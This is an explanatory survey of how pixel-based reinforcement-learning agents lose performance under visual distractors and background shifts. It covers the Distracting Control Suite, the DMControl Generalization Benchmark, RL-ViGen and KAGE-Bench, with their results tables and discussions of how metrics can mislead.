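# Visual distractors and background shifts in pixel-based reinforcement learning

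## How an agent learns from pixels, and what a visual change alters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. A pixel-based agent receives only images, such as the camera feed of a robot arm's workspace or rendered pictures of a simulated animal it is learning to control. Such agents can reach high scores and then fail when someone swaps the background, recolours the floor or moves a lamp, even though the task and its physics have not changed. Researchers studying visual distractors and background shifts try to measure this failure, explain it and find training methods that limit it.

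### The learning loop

At every time step the task is in some state s, which for a simulated animal consists of the positions and velocities of its body parts. The agent takes an action a, for instance a set of forces at the joints, and receives a numerical reward r. The physics then produces the next state. The agent's policy π is the rule it uses to pick actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. During training, most algorithms multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so nearer rewards count for more.

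Actor-critic methods split the learning between two networks. The critic estimates the Q-value Q(s, a), which is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The actor is the policy itself, and training pushes it towards actions with high Q-values. Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, describe a typical version based on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also pays the policy a bonus for keeping some randomness. The agent stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer, a large memory of past experience. Training draws random batches from the buffer and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared error

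(Q(s, a) − [r + γV(s′)])²

where V(s′) is an estimate of the next state's value, computed from a slowly updated copy of the critic. In words, the value now should equal the reward now plus the discounted value of what comes next. One transition can serve in many updates, which matters when experience is expensive.

An agent that learns from images never receives the state s. A single image cannot show how fast things are moving, so Yarats and colleagues stack three consecutive colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels, a total of 63,504 numbers. A convolutional encoder, a network that slides small filters across the image, compresses the stack into a vector of 50 numbers. The actor and critic take such vectors as input. The encoder contains over 90% of the agent's parameters.

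The actor and critic share the encoder's convolutional layers, but only the critic's error is used to update them. When Yarats and colleagues let the actor update these layers too, performance dropped, because each update also changed the Q-values the actor was learning from. The DrQ-v2 agent, introduced in *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021), also updates the encoder using only the critic's error. Unless the designer adds another objective, the encoder therefore learns to extract whatever helps the critic predict returns for the images in the replay buffer, and kinds of images missing from the buffer have no effect on what it learns.

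Learning to interpret images from reward alone is hard. Yarats and colleagues ran SAC on images and on the true state. On a task where a two-legged figure must walk, the image version scored 33 out of 1,000 and the state version scored 974. On a simpler task, swinging up a pole on a cart, the scores were 758 and 860. PlaNet, an agent in the same comparison that also learns to predict future images, scored 949 on the walking task. The images therefore contained the necessary information, but reward alone was too weak a signal for SAC to learn to extract it.

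### The DeepMind Control Suite

Those scores come from the *DeepMind Control Suite*, a set of simulated tasks that Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) built on the physics engine MuJoCo. Much of the research on visual distractors uses the suite or a modified copy. It remains a standard benchmark. *V-Simba* (2026), for example, evaluates on 18 of its tasks and reports that they range in difficulty from a state of 3 numbers with a one-dimensional action to a state of 223 numbers with 38 action dimensions.

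The "cheetah" is a good task to keep in mind. It is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, with 18 numbers in its state and 6 in its action. If v is its forward speed in metres per second, the reward at each step is

r(v) = max(0, min(v/10, 1))

Standing still or running backwards earns nothing, running at 4 m/s earns 0.4 per step, and running at 10 m/s or faster earns 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a cheetah that runs at a steady 4 m/s finishes with a return of 400. Nearly all tasks in the suite keep the reward between 0 and 1, which puts returns on a common scale from 0 to 1,000 and lets researchers average across tasks. A perfect 1,000 is usually out of reach, but *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020) treats any score below 800 as clearly sub-optimal.

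By default, the suite gives the agent measurements of the state. The pixel wrapper replaces these with rendered images. All the models share one set of colours and textures, and the background stays the same throughout training. An agent trained on the stock version has therefore seen its task in only one visual style.

### A visual shift is a change of policy

Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, a paper that presents a test suite built on a side-scrolling platform game, give a precise account of what changes when the picture changes. Their description of a task has three parts that matter here:

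- the dynamics P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- the reward r(s, a);
- the rendering kernel O_ξ(o | s), the probability that state s appears as image o.

The symbol ξ stands for the visual configuration: backgrounds, colours, lighting and so on. A visual shift is a change in ξ that leaves P and r alone. If J is the expected return, the generalization gap of a policy is

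Δ(π) = J(π; training configurations) − J(π; test configurations)

A gap near zero is not good news by itself, since a policy that fails in both places also has one.

A pixel policy π(a | o) maps images to actions. To find out what it does in a given *state*, one has to go through the renderer: take every image that the state might produce, look up the policy's action probabilities for that image, and average them, weighting each image by its likelihood. Cherepanov and colleagues name the result the induced state policy:

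π_ξ(a | s) = Σₒ π(a | o) O_ξ(o | s)

(For a continuous range of images, the sum becomes an integral.) A visual shift leaves the network's weights unchanged but changes O_ξ, and therefore π_ξ. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that running the pixel policy π under configuration ξ gives the same distribution of states and actions as running π_ξ in the underlying task with direct access to the state, so the expected returns are also equal.

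The proof is by induction on time steps. At each step, the renderer produces an image from the current state, the policy picks an action from that image alone, and the physics produces the next state from only the current state and action. The image therefore affects the future only through the action, and averaging over images gives action probabilities of π_ξ(a | s). Both processes start from the same distribution of states, choose actions with the same probabilities and obey the same physics, so they agree at the first step, hence at the second, and so on to the end of the episode. The return, distance travelled and success rate depend only on states and actions, so they agree too.

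The entire generalization gap is therefore the difference in return between two state policies in the same task, with the same physics. After the visual change, the agent in effect follows a different policy, usually a worse one.

A few wrong actions can greatly reduce the return, because their effects add up over an episode. In an invented example, a walker's stride has thirty poses, one per time step, and each correct action earns 1 point, so a faultless episode of 1,000 steps earns 1,000. A new background shifts the encoder's output just enough to make the agent choose the wrong action in the tenth, twentieth and thirtieth poses. A wrong action earns nothing and topples the walker, which then needs 40 steps without reward to get up before it goes on to the next pose. Every 50 steps now earn 9 points, and the return falls from 1,000 to 180. The agent makes only 20 wrong decisions in the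 whole episode, 2% of the total, but the walker spends 800 steps getting up.

The theorem assumes a memoryless policy, one whose action depends only on the current observation. The baseline agent in *KAGE-Bench* satisfies this condition because it receives a single frame. An agent that receives three stacked frames does not strictly satisfy it, because its action also depends on the two previous states. If the renderer draws each state in one fixed way, the argument still holds when the last three states are treated as one large state.

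When the background is random, the return depends on how often the renderer picks it, even if the new background is equally common overall. If the renderer in the walker example picks between the old and the new background at random at every step, the induced policy is right half of the time in the three critical poses, and the return is roughly 320. If it picks only once, before the episode starts, half of the episodes return 1,000 and half return 180, an average of 590. The theorem covers the first case directly, since it assumes a fresh draw of the image at each step. It also covers the second if we apply it to each background separately and then average the results. A video playing behind the walker fits neither case, because each frame determines the next, so the position in the video has to become part of the state.

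### Distractors as a second, independent world

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, work out that idea. Their illustration is an agent that walks through a park beside a pond. Its camera picks up ducks, ripples, swaying trees and changing sunlight, all of which follow patterns over time and none of which bears on where the agent is going. They model such a situation as an exogenous block Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard formal description of a task by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.) The full hidden state has two parts, the task state s and an irrelevant or "exogenous" part e, and the transition probabilities split into a product:

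T(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T(e′ | e)

The second factor does not include the action a, so the walker's actions don't affect the ducks. The first factor does not include e, so the ducks don't affect how the walker moves. The starting values of s and e are also independent, and the reward does not depend on e. A distractor is any visible part of e.

The word "block" refers to a further assumption, that two different hidden states never produce the same image. This means a perfect encoder exists, one that reads s off any image and discards e. A learning algorithm may not find it, but the benefit of doing so is large. With 100 positions on the path and 1,000 arrangements of ducks (again invented numbers), an encoder that keeps everything must distinguish 100,000 situations, while the perfect one must distinguish only 100.

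The factorization fits the test environments well. *DMC-VB* (2024), a dataset of Control Suite tasks with visual distractors, puts joint positions, velocities and the goal's location in s, and the camera viewpoint, the background and the colour of the agent's body in e. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) treats a background video as a frame counter that goes up by one at each step and restarts when the video ends. The definition is still in use, for example in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026), which applies it to learning from video.

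It is still an idealization. *DMC-VB* points out that in driving, the scenery is exogenous but the other vehicles are not, even though they also clutter the image. If a duck passes in front of the camera and hides a fork in the path, two different task states can look identical for a moment. This breaks the block assumption even though the duck is still irrelevant to the walk.

### Two test protocols

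Training and testing have the same task dynamics and rewards, but may differ in how e behaves. Researchers use two setups. In a **zero-shot test**, the agent trains on clean images, with e held constant, and then faces changed images without further learning. In **training with distractors**, e varies while the agent learns.

Scores from zero-shot tests and from training with distractors are not comparable, because the agent learns from different evidence in each. In the zero-shot protocol, every image in the replay buffer has the same background, so the agent cannot learn from the data that the background is irrelevant, and the critic is not penalized for using it. The test measures how well the agent handles a kind of variation it has never seen. When distractors are present in training, similar task states appear with many different backgrounds, and a critic whose estimates depend on the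 background makes larger errors. The agent can learn from reward what to ignore, but it must do so while learning the task, and the final score reflects both.

Two agents can get the same test score for different reasons. One might score 950 on clean images and 500 in a zero-shot test with videos, a generalization gap of 450. That agent mastered the task but did worse when the images changed. Another might train and test on the same videos and score 500 throughout. It has no generalization gap, but it never mastered the task.

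An agent trained with distractors can be tested on the same videos or on new ones. Luo and colleagues compared the two tests for seven methods on 14 pixel-based Control Suite tasks. With greyscale videos, the usual choice in studies of bisimulation metrics (distances between states based on their rewards and futures), even plain SAC did only slightly worse on unseen videos than on the training videos. Generalizing across coloured videos was considerably harder. Luo and colleagues criticize most earlier bisimulation studies for reporting only the return on unseen greyscale videos, which doesn't separate robustness to noise from generalization to new noise.

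Luo and colleagues also trained agents with a single still photograph as the background and tested them with other photographs. Every method struggled, which they attribute to the lack of variation in a still image. The photograph counts as a distractor in training, but e never changes, so for the agent the experiment is close to a zero-shot test.

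## The Distracting Control Suite: moving backgrounds, colours and cameras

Earlier studies each added their own distractors to the DeepMind Control Suite, which made results hard to compare. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), a robotics group at Google, wanted a common benchmark. In *The Distracting Control Suite*, they ran both test protocols on the same tasks with the same agents, and later researchers still copy scores from their tables.

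The Distracting Control Suite uses six Control Suite tasks: catching a ball in a cup, swinging up a pole on a cart, running as a cheetah, spinning a hinged object with a finger, reaching a target with a jointed arm, and walking. It alters the camera, colours and background just before the renderer draws each image, without changing the physics or rewards.

### How the suite changes the picture

Difficulty scales between 0 and 1 set the strength of the distractors. For the camera, the scale β_cam limits how far the viewpoint can swing sideways, rise and roll. Each of these three angles can reach at most

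πβ_cam / 2

and if r₀ is the original distance from camera to agent, the new distance r lies in the range

r₀(1 − 0.5β_cam) ≤ r ≤ r₀(1 + 1.5β_cam)

At β_cam = 0.1, the camera's angles stay within 9 degrees and its distance within 0.95 to 1.15 times the original. At 0.2, the limits are 18 degrees and 0.9 to 1.3 times. At 1, they are 90 degrees and 0.5 to 2.5 times. The camera still points at the agent, or at the agent's starting position in tasks where the original camera is fixed.

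The colour distractor recolours every body in the scene, including the agent's. It draws each new red, green and blue value uniformly between x − β_rgb and x + β_rgb, where x is the channel's original value on a scale from 0 to 1.

The backgrounds come from DAVIS 2017, a collection of short real-world videos with 60 clips for training and 30 for validation. The software projects the clips onto the skybox, the surface that surrounds the simulated scene. In most tasks the floor would hide much of the video, so Stone and colleagues made it partly or wholly transparent. They left it opaque in the cheetah and walker tasks, where the agent needs to see the ground. The number of videos usually sets the difficulty, but one experiment fades a video into the original skybox with weight β_bg.

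All three distractors come in a static and a dynamic version. In the static setting, the software draws a camera pose, a set of colours and a single video frame at the start of each episode and keeps them until the end. In the dynamic setting, they change smoothly from image to image:

- The camera has a velocity that follows a random walk, so it drifts through its allowed range.
- Each colour channel takes a small random step with a standard deviation of 0.03β_rgb. At β_rgb = 0.1, this adds up to a typical drift of about 0.03 after 100 steps.
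- The video plays forwards or backwards and reverses direction when it reaches either end, so there are never any cuts.

Here, the irrelevant state e in the exogenous model must include the camera's velocity and the video's direction of play, because either the previous or the next frame in the video can follow a given frame.

### Trained on clean images, tested on changed ones

Stone and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, SAC and QT-Opt. QT-Opt has a critic but no actor network, and picks actions by sampling candidates and searching for the one with the highest Q-value. They ran each algorithm on its own, with RAD (one random crop of each training image) and with DrQ (an average over two random crops). Every agent trained for 500,000 environment steps, with five random seeds per task, and then played 100 test episodes.

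On clean images, the four agents that used cropping averaged between 801 and 836 across the six tasks, compared with 265 for plain SAC and 372 for plain QT-Opt. SAC+RAD had the highest average, 836, but it was statistically indistinguishable from QT-Opt+RAD's 820.

In the zero-shot test, Stone and colleagues took these agents and turned up one distractor at a time. The best agents lost half their score at

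- β_rgb = 0.6 for colours,
- β_cam = 0.2 for the camera,
- β_bg below 0.1 for the background.

The three scales have different units, so comparing how the distractors change the image is more useful than comparing the raw numbers. At β_rgb = 0.6, a grey body can turn almost any colour. At β_cam = 0.2, the view swings by no more than 18 degrees, which would hardly confuse a person. At β_bg = 0.1, the background is still nine-tenths original skybox and only one-tenth video. Part of the difference may be due to area, since the background usually fills far more of the image than the bodies do.

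Static and dynamic distractors reduced performance about equally in this test. An unfamiliar image is apparently enough to disrupt an agent trained on clean images, even if nothing in it moves.

### Training with the distractors present

When Stone and colleagues included the distractors in training as well, scores improved for camera changes and improved greatly for backgrounds. Training on colour changes hardly helped, but mild recolouring had lowered scores only a little to begin with.

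The ranking of the distractors therefore depends on the protocol. In the dynamic setting, QT-Opt+RAD kept 83% of its clean score when trained with eight background videos, but only 52% with a moving camera at β_cam = 0.2. Backgrounds were the worst distractor for an agent that had never seen one, but they were much easier to learn to ignore than a moving viewpoint. With static distractors, the two had about the same effect (54% and 57%).

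Movement helped during training, although it had made no difference in the zero-shot test. Agents that trained with videos or drifting cameras scored higher than agents that trained with a new still frame or a new fixed pose in each episode. Stone and colleagues suggest that this is because the dynamic setting shows the agent more variety. Over 500,000 steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps, an agent in the static setting sees at most 500 backgrounds, while an agent in the dynamic setting sees a new frame at almost every step.

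They also varied the number of background videos used in training and tested each agent on the 30 validation videos, which it had never seen. As the number of training videos rose, scores on them fell, because the agent had to handle more backgrounds in the same training time. Scores on unseen videos rose at first and then levelled off. Stone and colleagues conclude that generalization to new backgrounds is limited and that adding more scenes does not fix it.

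That conclusion may hold only for their agents. In *Robust Robotic Control from Pixels using Contrastive Recurrent State-Space Models*, Srivastava, Talbott and colleagues (2021) trained several newer agents on either 2 or 60 DAVIS videos and tested them on the validation set. The average score of their own agent, CoRe, over the six tasks rose from 665 with 2 videos to 855 with 60. The average for CURL, which lacks CoRe's memory and prediction of future images, fell from 593 to 525. This shows that how much an agent gains from extra videos depends heavily on how it learns, although two points per agent are too few to locate a plateau.

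### All three distractors at once

The main benchmark combines the camera, colour and background distractors, during training as well as testing. The "easy" level sets β_cam and β_rgb to 0.1 and uses 4 videos. The "medium" level sets both to 0.2 and uses 8 videos. The code that Google Research released also defines a "hard" level, with scales of 0.3 and no cap on the number of videos, but Stone and colleagues report no results for it. Their average returns for the other levels were:

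| Agent | Clean | Easy, static | Easy, dynamic | Medium, static | Medium, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 265 | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |
| SAC+RAD | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| SAC+DrQ | 808 | 166 | 199 | 126 | 89 |
| QT-Opt | 372 | 149 | 118 | 109 | 87 |
| QT-Opt+RAD | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |
| QT-Opt+DrQ | 801 | 299 | 265 | 170 | 102 |

SAC+RAD lost more than two-thirds of its return even on the easy level, where the camera stayed within 9 degrees of its usual place. The agents mostly failed to learn the tasks. Unfamiliarity with the distractors can't be the main reason for the loss, because the agents had trained with them for the full 500,000 steps.

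Distractors also changed the ranking of the methods. SAC+RAD and QT-Opt+RAD were level on clean images, but QT-Opt+RAD was well ahead on the easy benchmark. The reason is unclear. Tuning doesn't obviously explain it, since Stone and colleagues used published settings throughout, and QT-Opt's settings came from experiments on states while SAC+DrQ's came from experiments on pixels.

To test whether scores of 89 and 103 reflected even a poor grasp of the task, Stone and colleagues trained a "blind" baseline. They kept the medium settings but turned the camera to face backwards, so the agent saw nothing relevant to its task. A blind agent can still earn some reward. For example, a cheetah that kicks in a fixed rhythm may move forward a little. In the dynamic medium setting, the sighted agents barely beat the blind ones, so they were getting almost no use out of the camera.

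Some of the individual scores show the same pattern. In that setting, plain SAC scored 78 on the walking task and 57 on the cheetah task, while SAC+RAD scored 31 and 14. Random cropping, which had tripled SAC's average score on clean images, lowered its score on both tasks.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On the easy level, QT-Opt+RAD scored much higher with static distractors than with dynamic ones on the finger-spinning task (711 against 393), but much lower on the reaching task (181 against 428). Some results also varied widely, and five seeds are too few to average out that variation. On the walking task, SAC+RAD scored 762 without distractors, with a standard error of 184, and 249 in the easy dynamic setting, with a standard error of 138. Differences of 20 or 30 points in the table's averages should therefore not carry much weight.

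### Do distractors compound?

Stone and colleagues compared the combined damage with what the separate distractors would predict. For each agent they took the scores from training with a single distractor and divided them by the clean score. QT-Opt+RAD in the easy dynamic setting kept 0.80 of its return with the camera distractor, 0.97 with colours and 0.87 with backgrounds. If each distractor removed the same share of the return regardless of the others, the agent would keep

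0.80 × 0.97 × 0.87 ≈ 0.68

of its clean score of 820, or about 555. It actually scored 343, a fraction of 0.42.

They made this comparison for the four agents with cropping, at both levels and in both settings. The measured fraction was below the product in all 16 cases. The gap was sometimes very small, as in the easy static setting, where SAC+RAD kept 0.22 and the product was 0.24. It was proportionally largest in the dynamic medium setting, where QT-Opt+RAD kept 0.13 and the product was 0.39. The blind baseline suggests that this larger gap is an underestimate, because an agent that can use nothing it sees still keeps some of its return, so the fraction can't fall much further.

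Distractors may be harder to filter out in combination, for example because a moving camera makes it harder to tell a recoloured leg from a moving background. Or they may only slow learning, so that agents facing all three run out of training steps. We can't tell which explanation is right from results at a fixed 500,000 steps, but there is some evidence that training time matters. In the dynamic medium setting, Srivastava and colleagues' agent, CoRe, averaged 480 after 500,000 steps and 684 after a million.

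Tests on finished robot policies avoid this ambiguity, because the policy no longer learns when the picture changes. Their results conflict:

- Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, tested policies that had learned by copying demonstrations. In simulation, 16 of 21 pairs of changes gave success rates within 6% of the rate for the harder change alone. On a real robot, a new table texture cut success from 91.7% to 52.8%, and adding a new background to the new texture left it at 55.6%.
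- Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested OpenVLA-OFT, a robot policy built on a large pretrained model, with pairs of changes to things like the camera, lighting, background and starting pose. Pairs consistently did worse than the product of the two separate success rates.

Some of the conflict comes from how the combined effect is measured. Suppose a camera change leaves 0.80 of the successes and a colour change leaves 0.97. Together they would leave 0.80 if the combination is no worse than the harder change, or 0.78 if the two do damage independently. A tolerance of 6% is too wide to distinguish these results. It is narrow enough to distinguish either from a fraction like 0.42, but Xie and colleagues found no drop that large for most pairs. On the real robot, they had also picked the factors that varied most in the training data, which probably made the combinations easier.

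Average success rates may hide how changes interact. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) ran robot policies from 400 fixed starting situations, first with each of six changes alone and then with all six together. Only three of the changes, those to the camera, lighting and image quality, alter how the scene looks. At the middle severity, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded under each change alone but failed under the combination in 13.5% of the situations. In another 13.75%, it failed under at least one change alone but succeeded under all six. These two groups almost exactly cancelled out, so the averages showed no interaction even though the groups made up more than a quarter of the situations. For other policies and severities, one group was larger than the other.

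Stone and colleagues measured consistent compounding across their own agents, but this is not a general rule. One cannot work out a combined score from separate ones, or the reverse.

### Comparing scores from different papers

All of the agents in the original study use algorithms published by 2020, and a newer method scores much higher on the easy level. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 701 in the easy dynamic setting after 500,000 steps, compared with 270 for SAC+RAD and 343 for QT-Opt+RAD after the same number of steps in the original study. The newer agent was tested on four validation videos that it had not seen in training. The original description of the combined benchmark doesn't mention separate test videos, so the older scores may come from an easier test. If so, the improvement is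 larger than the difference between the scores.

Other differences in set-up are harder to allow for. The choice of background videos alone can change scores greatly. In published results with driving videos in the background, DBC, an agent based on a bisimulation metric, scored 650 on the cart-and-pole task and 550 on the walking task. When Srivastava and colleagues ran its published code with two DAVIS videos for training, it scored 198 and 158.

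Some papers keep the suite's name but change the distractors. *TaskSense* (2026) uses only the backgrounds, without the original's changing colours and drifting camera, and draws a new random DAVIS frame at every step instead of playing the video in order. The background therefore flickers, with no continuity that an agent could learn to predict. Scores from this version aren't comparable with scores from the original benchmark.

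## Later test suites, and which visual changes do the most damage

The Distracting Control Suite was one of several test suites that appeared around 2020. Most of the others, including the later ones, use only the zero-shot protocol. They differ mainly in how many visual changes they make at once, which determines how much can be learned from a low score.

### Colours, videos and floors on the Control Suite

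Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which soon became a standard zero-shot test. Agents train on five Control Suite tasks for 500,000 steps and then face four kinds of test:

- *color-easy* and *color-hard* give the background, the floor and the agent new random colours, which differ more from the originals on the hard level;
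- *video-easy* replaces the skybox with a natural video;
- *video-hard* replaces the whole background with a video. As *Focus On What Matters* (2024) points out, this also removes the floor and the walker's shadow.

RAD, the agent that trains on randomly cropped images, had these average returns in Hansen and Wang's tests:

| Task | color-easy | color-hard | video-easy | video-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
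| Walker, walk | 636 | 400 | 606 | 56 |
| Walker, stand | 807 | 644 | 745 | 231 |
| Cart-and-pole, swing up | 763 | 590 | 373 | 110 |

The step from video-easy to video-hard adds more video but also removes the ground, which the walker needs to see, so the difference between the last two columns can't be attributed to video alone. Hansen and Wang suspect that the weaker agents had learned to use cues like shadows, which correlate with reward in training and may be missing in the test. Similarly, the colour levels recolour the agent, floor and background together, so we can't tell from a low score which of the three mattered.

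Hansen and Wang also built a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a cube to a target. Their basic agent's return fell from 14.5 in training to 7.2 with random colours and 0.9 with video backgrounds. The effects of individual changes are even harder to separate here, because both tests also altered the camera, lighting and textures.

Grigsby and Qi (2020), in *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*, had taken a cleaner approach a month earlier. Their modified Control Suite can switch each kind of change on or off separately. They trained agents on the original graphics of six tasks and tested each agent on 100 random variants of every kind. For SAC with random cropping, the returns average out across the tasks as follows:

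| What changes | Average return | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 891 | – |
| Lighting | 779 | 13% |
| Camera | 528 | 41% |
| Body colour | 478 | 46% |
| Floor texture | 231 | 74% |
| Background | 183 | 80% |
| Everything | 63 | 93% |

On the walking task, a new floor texture alone cut the return from 919 to 31, while a new background cut it to 106. The missing floor in video-hard may therefore explain much of the walker's drop in return there.

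Part of the DMControl Generalization Benchmark has become too easy to be a useful test. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (2021) omitted color-easy as already solved but still found room for improvement on video-hard.

### RL-ViGen: more tasks and more kinds of change

Five tasks with simulated bodies against a simple backdrop are a narrow basis for claims about robots. In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) worried that researchers were tuning their methods to such benchmarks. Their suite covers walking robots, table-top manipulation, dexterous hands, indoor navigation and driving. It can vary appearance, lighting, camera view, scene structure and embodiment (the type of robot).

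The last two tests are not visual shifts in the sense defined earlier. Agents trained on highways had to drive through tunnels and roundabouts, and agents trained with one robot arm had to control a different model. All the methods did poorly on both tests. Yuan and colleagues note that such changes alter the available actions and the transition probabilities as well as the image, so the failures can't be attributed to vision alone. It is also unclear whether the weather changed in the driving test. Yuan and colleagues say in one place that the test was run in hard rain at sunset, and in another that the weather was the same as in training.

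Even the purely visual levels mix several changes. In table-top manipulation, the easiest level changes the background, the next adds a moving light and a recoloured robot arm, and the hardest adds a video. If an agent succeeds at the first level and fails at the second, the cause could be either the light or the arm's new colour.

RL-ViGen is more useful for comparing methods. Yuan and colleagues ran eight of them in one code base, and none was best everywhere. PIE-G, whose encoder was pretrained on ordinary photographs, did best at indoor navigation. SRM, which randomly removes coarse or fine detail from its training images, did best at driving, where rain and darkness change how much fine detail the camera picks up. SGQN, which trains the critic to rely on the most influential pixels, did best with large camera changes but did badly in first-person tasks, where the agent's own body isn't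 in the picture.

In the driving test, DrQ kept some of its performance in new weather, but probably not because it had learned to generalize. Yuan and colleagues suspect that its policy had collapsed and produced much the same distribution of actions for every image. Such a policy has no generalization gap because its actions don't depend on the camera image.

The suite is still in use. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) followed its protocol with seven kinds of visual change, where most earlier studies had used two (background colours and background videos). It compared nine agents on six Control Suite tasks and four manipulation tasks. The paper's own agent did best on the Control Suite, averaging 778, about a quarter more than DrQ-v2's 626. On the manipulation tasks, it averaged 132, more than three times DrQ-v2's 41. The two sets of tasks are scored on different scales, so their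 averages aren't comparable, but the methods differ far more clearly on the manipulation tasks.

Park and colleagues also report the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results. For TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned world model, the ordinary mean on the manipulation tasks was 40.2 and the interquartile mean was 1.7. A minority of episodes went well and most earned almost nothing, which the ordinary mean alone would not show.

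### KAGE-Bench: one change at a time

The most systematic attempt to isolate individual changes is *KAGE-Bench*, for which Cherepanov and colleagues built their own game. A character runs to the right through a two-dimensional level whose ground rises and falls in steps, and it has to jump to get past them. The agent sees one colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and chooses among eight combinations of left, right and jump. The reward at each step is

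0.2 × (new ground covered) − 10 if it jumps − 0.1 − 5 if it makes no horizontal progress

An episode lasts 500 steps and counts as a success if the character gets at least 490 pixels from the start. At the default speed of one pixel per step, the character can waste at most ten steps.

The benchmark consists of 34 pairs of configurations, each with one for training and one for testing. The two configurations are meant to differ in a single visual parameter, although one pair changes both the shape and the colour of the character. For each pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten agents with different random seeds for 25 million steps each, 340 runs in all. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an actor-critic algorithm that learns only from data collected by its current policy and limits how much each update changes the policy.

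They sort the pairs into six groups, or axes. "Filters" alter the whole image, for example its brightness, hue or sharpness. "Effects" add coloured points of light. "Layout" is the colour of the ground, and "distractors" are extra characters or moving shapes. Success is the fraction of successful episodes, and the losses compare the test configurations with the training ones:

| Axis | Pairs | Success, training → test | Success lost | Distance lost | Return lost (points) |
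|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 9 | 0.83 → 0.11 | 86.8% | 12% | 448 |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 → 0.16 | 80.5% | 21% | 501 |
| Layout colour | 1 | 0.86 → 0.32 | 62.8% | 4% | 161 |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 → 0.42 | 53.3% | 30% | 818 |
| Distractors | 6 | 0.81 → 0.56 | 30.9% | 4% | 129 |
| Agent appearance | 5 | 0.76 → 0.60 | 21.1% | 2% | 116 |

Which visual change does the most damage depends on the measure. Filters are the worst by success, with backgrounds fourth, but backgrounds are the worst by both distance and return.

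The background average of 53.3% is also far from the loss in any of the ten pairs, which fall into two groups. In five pairs, the agent trained on a plain black background and lost between 92% and 99% of its success when tested on a different one: 98.9% on random noise, 92.2% on plain purple, and 93.3% on a collection of 128 pictures. In the other five, it trained on pictures or on several colours and lost at most 19%. It lost 9.6% going from one picture to another, and had no measurable loss going from three pictures to a new one.

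The effect of distractors varies just as much. When the player's character was a skeleton, adding other characters of 27 different kinds had no effect on success, and adding more skeletons reduced it by only 1.4%. These extras stay at fixed places in the level and scroll out of view. When the extras followed the camera instead, skeletons reduced success by 31.4% and a mixture of characters reduced it by 14.4%. The largest drop, 92%, came from seven drifting shapes with the same form and colour as the player's character. Clutter alone seems fairly harmless to this agent, but the agent fails when it can't tell which object it controls, and the problem doesn't go away after a few steps.

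### How return and distance hide failure

Two visual changes in the benchmark reduced the agent's average return by almost the same amount but had very different effects on its success. Switching from one background picture to another lowered average return by 170 points and success by 9.6%. Changing the ground from cyan to red lowered average return by 161 points and success by 62.8%.

The reward formula makes this possible because a loss of 160 points can mean either 16 unnecessary jumps, which need not slow the character down, or about 30 steps stuck against a ledge, which guarantee failure. The average distances fit this explanation, falling by 7 pixels with the new picture and by 18 with the red ground.

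Distance can be even more misleading. Under random colour jitter, the average distance rose from 407 to 421 pixels while success fell from 0.80 to 0.07, probably because the training average mixes two kinds of run. Eight perfect agents and two complete failures would produce a success rate of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.13, and the two failures would pull down the average distance in training. Under jitter, most agents probably got fairly far but rarely far enough to succeed.

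The success rate has the opposite weakness, because a near miss counts as a total failure. In greyscale, agents that had covered 499 pixels in training still covered 436, or 87% of that distance, but their success rate dropped from 1.00 to 0.02. Cherepanov and colleagues say they did not choose the threshold of 490 to exaggerate the gaps, and it does correspond to a nearly complete run. With a threshold of 400, the drop in greyscale would probably be much smaller.

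A high success rate doesn't prove that the agent uses the image, either. Cherepanov and colleagues tested a fixed policy that ignores the image and presses right and jump at every step. It succeeded in 59% of episodes. That is more than the trained agents managed on average under changed filters, lights, ground colours, backgrounds or distractors, and about the same as they managed with a changed character. But the fixed policy's return was about −5,000, because each of its 500 jumps loses 10 points. The best trained agents scored around −10, or roughly six jumps per episode. If a new training method raised success under visual changes, one would also have to check the return to rule out that the agent had simply started jumping all the time.

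### How far to trust the ranking

Several features of *KAGE-Bench* limit what its ranking of axes can show.

For each run, Cherepanov and colleagues took the best value of each measure across all checkpoints, separately for the training and test configurations. The settings imply about five checkpoints per run. They chose this method to find out how much transfer is achievable, since test performance can peak and then decline. But a real user wouldn't have the test results needed to pick the best checkpoint, so the test scores are somewhat optimistic. A run's best distance and best success rate may also come from different checkpoints.

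The 34 pairs were chosen after a trial run with the same kind of PPO agent, so that the set would include both severe and mild failures. The average for each axis therefore depends partly on which pairs were kept. Without the five black backgrounds, background changes would appear to be a minor problem instead of a serious one. The layout figure comes from one pair, and the lighting effects figure from three.

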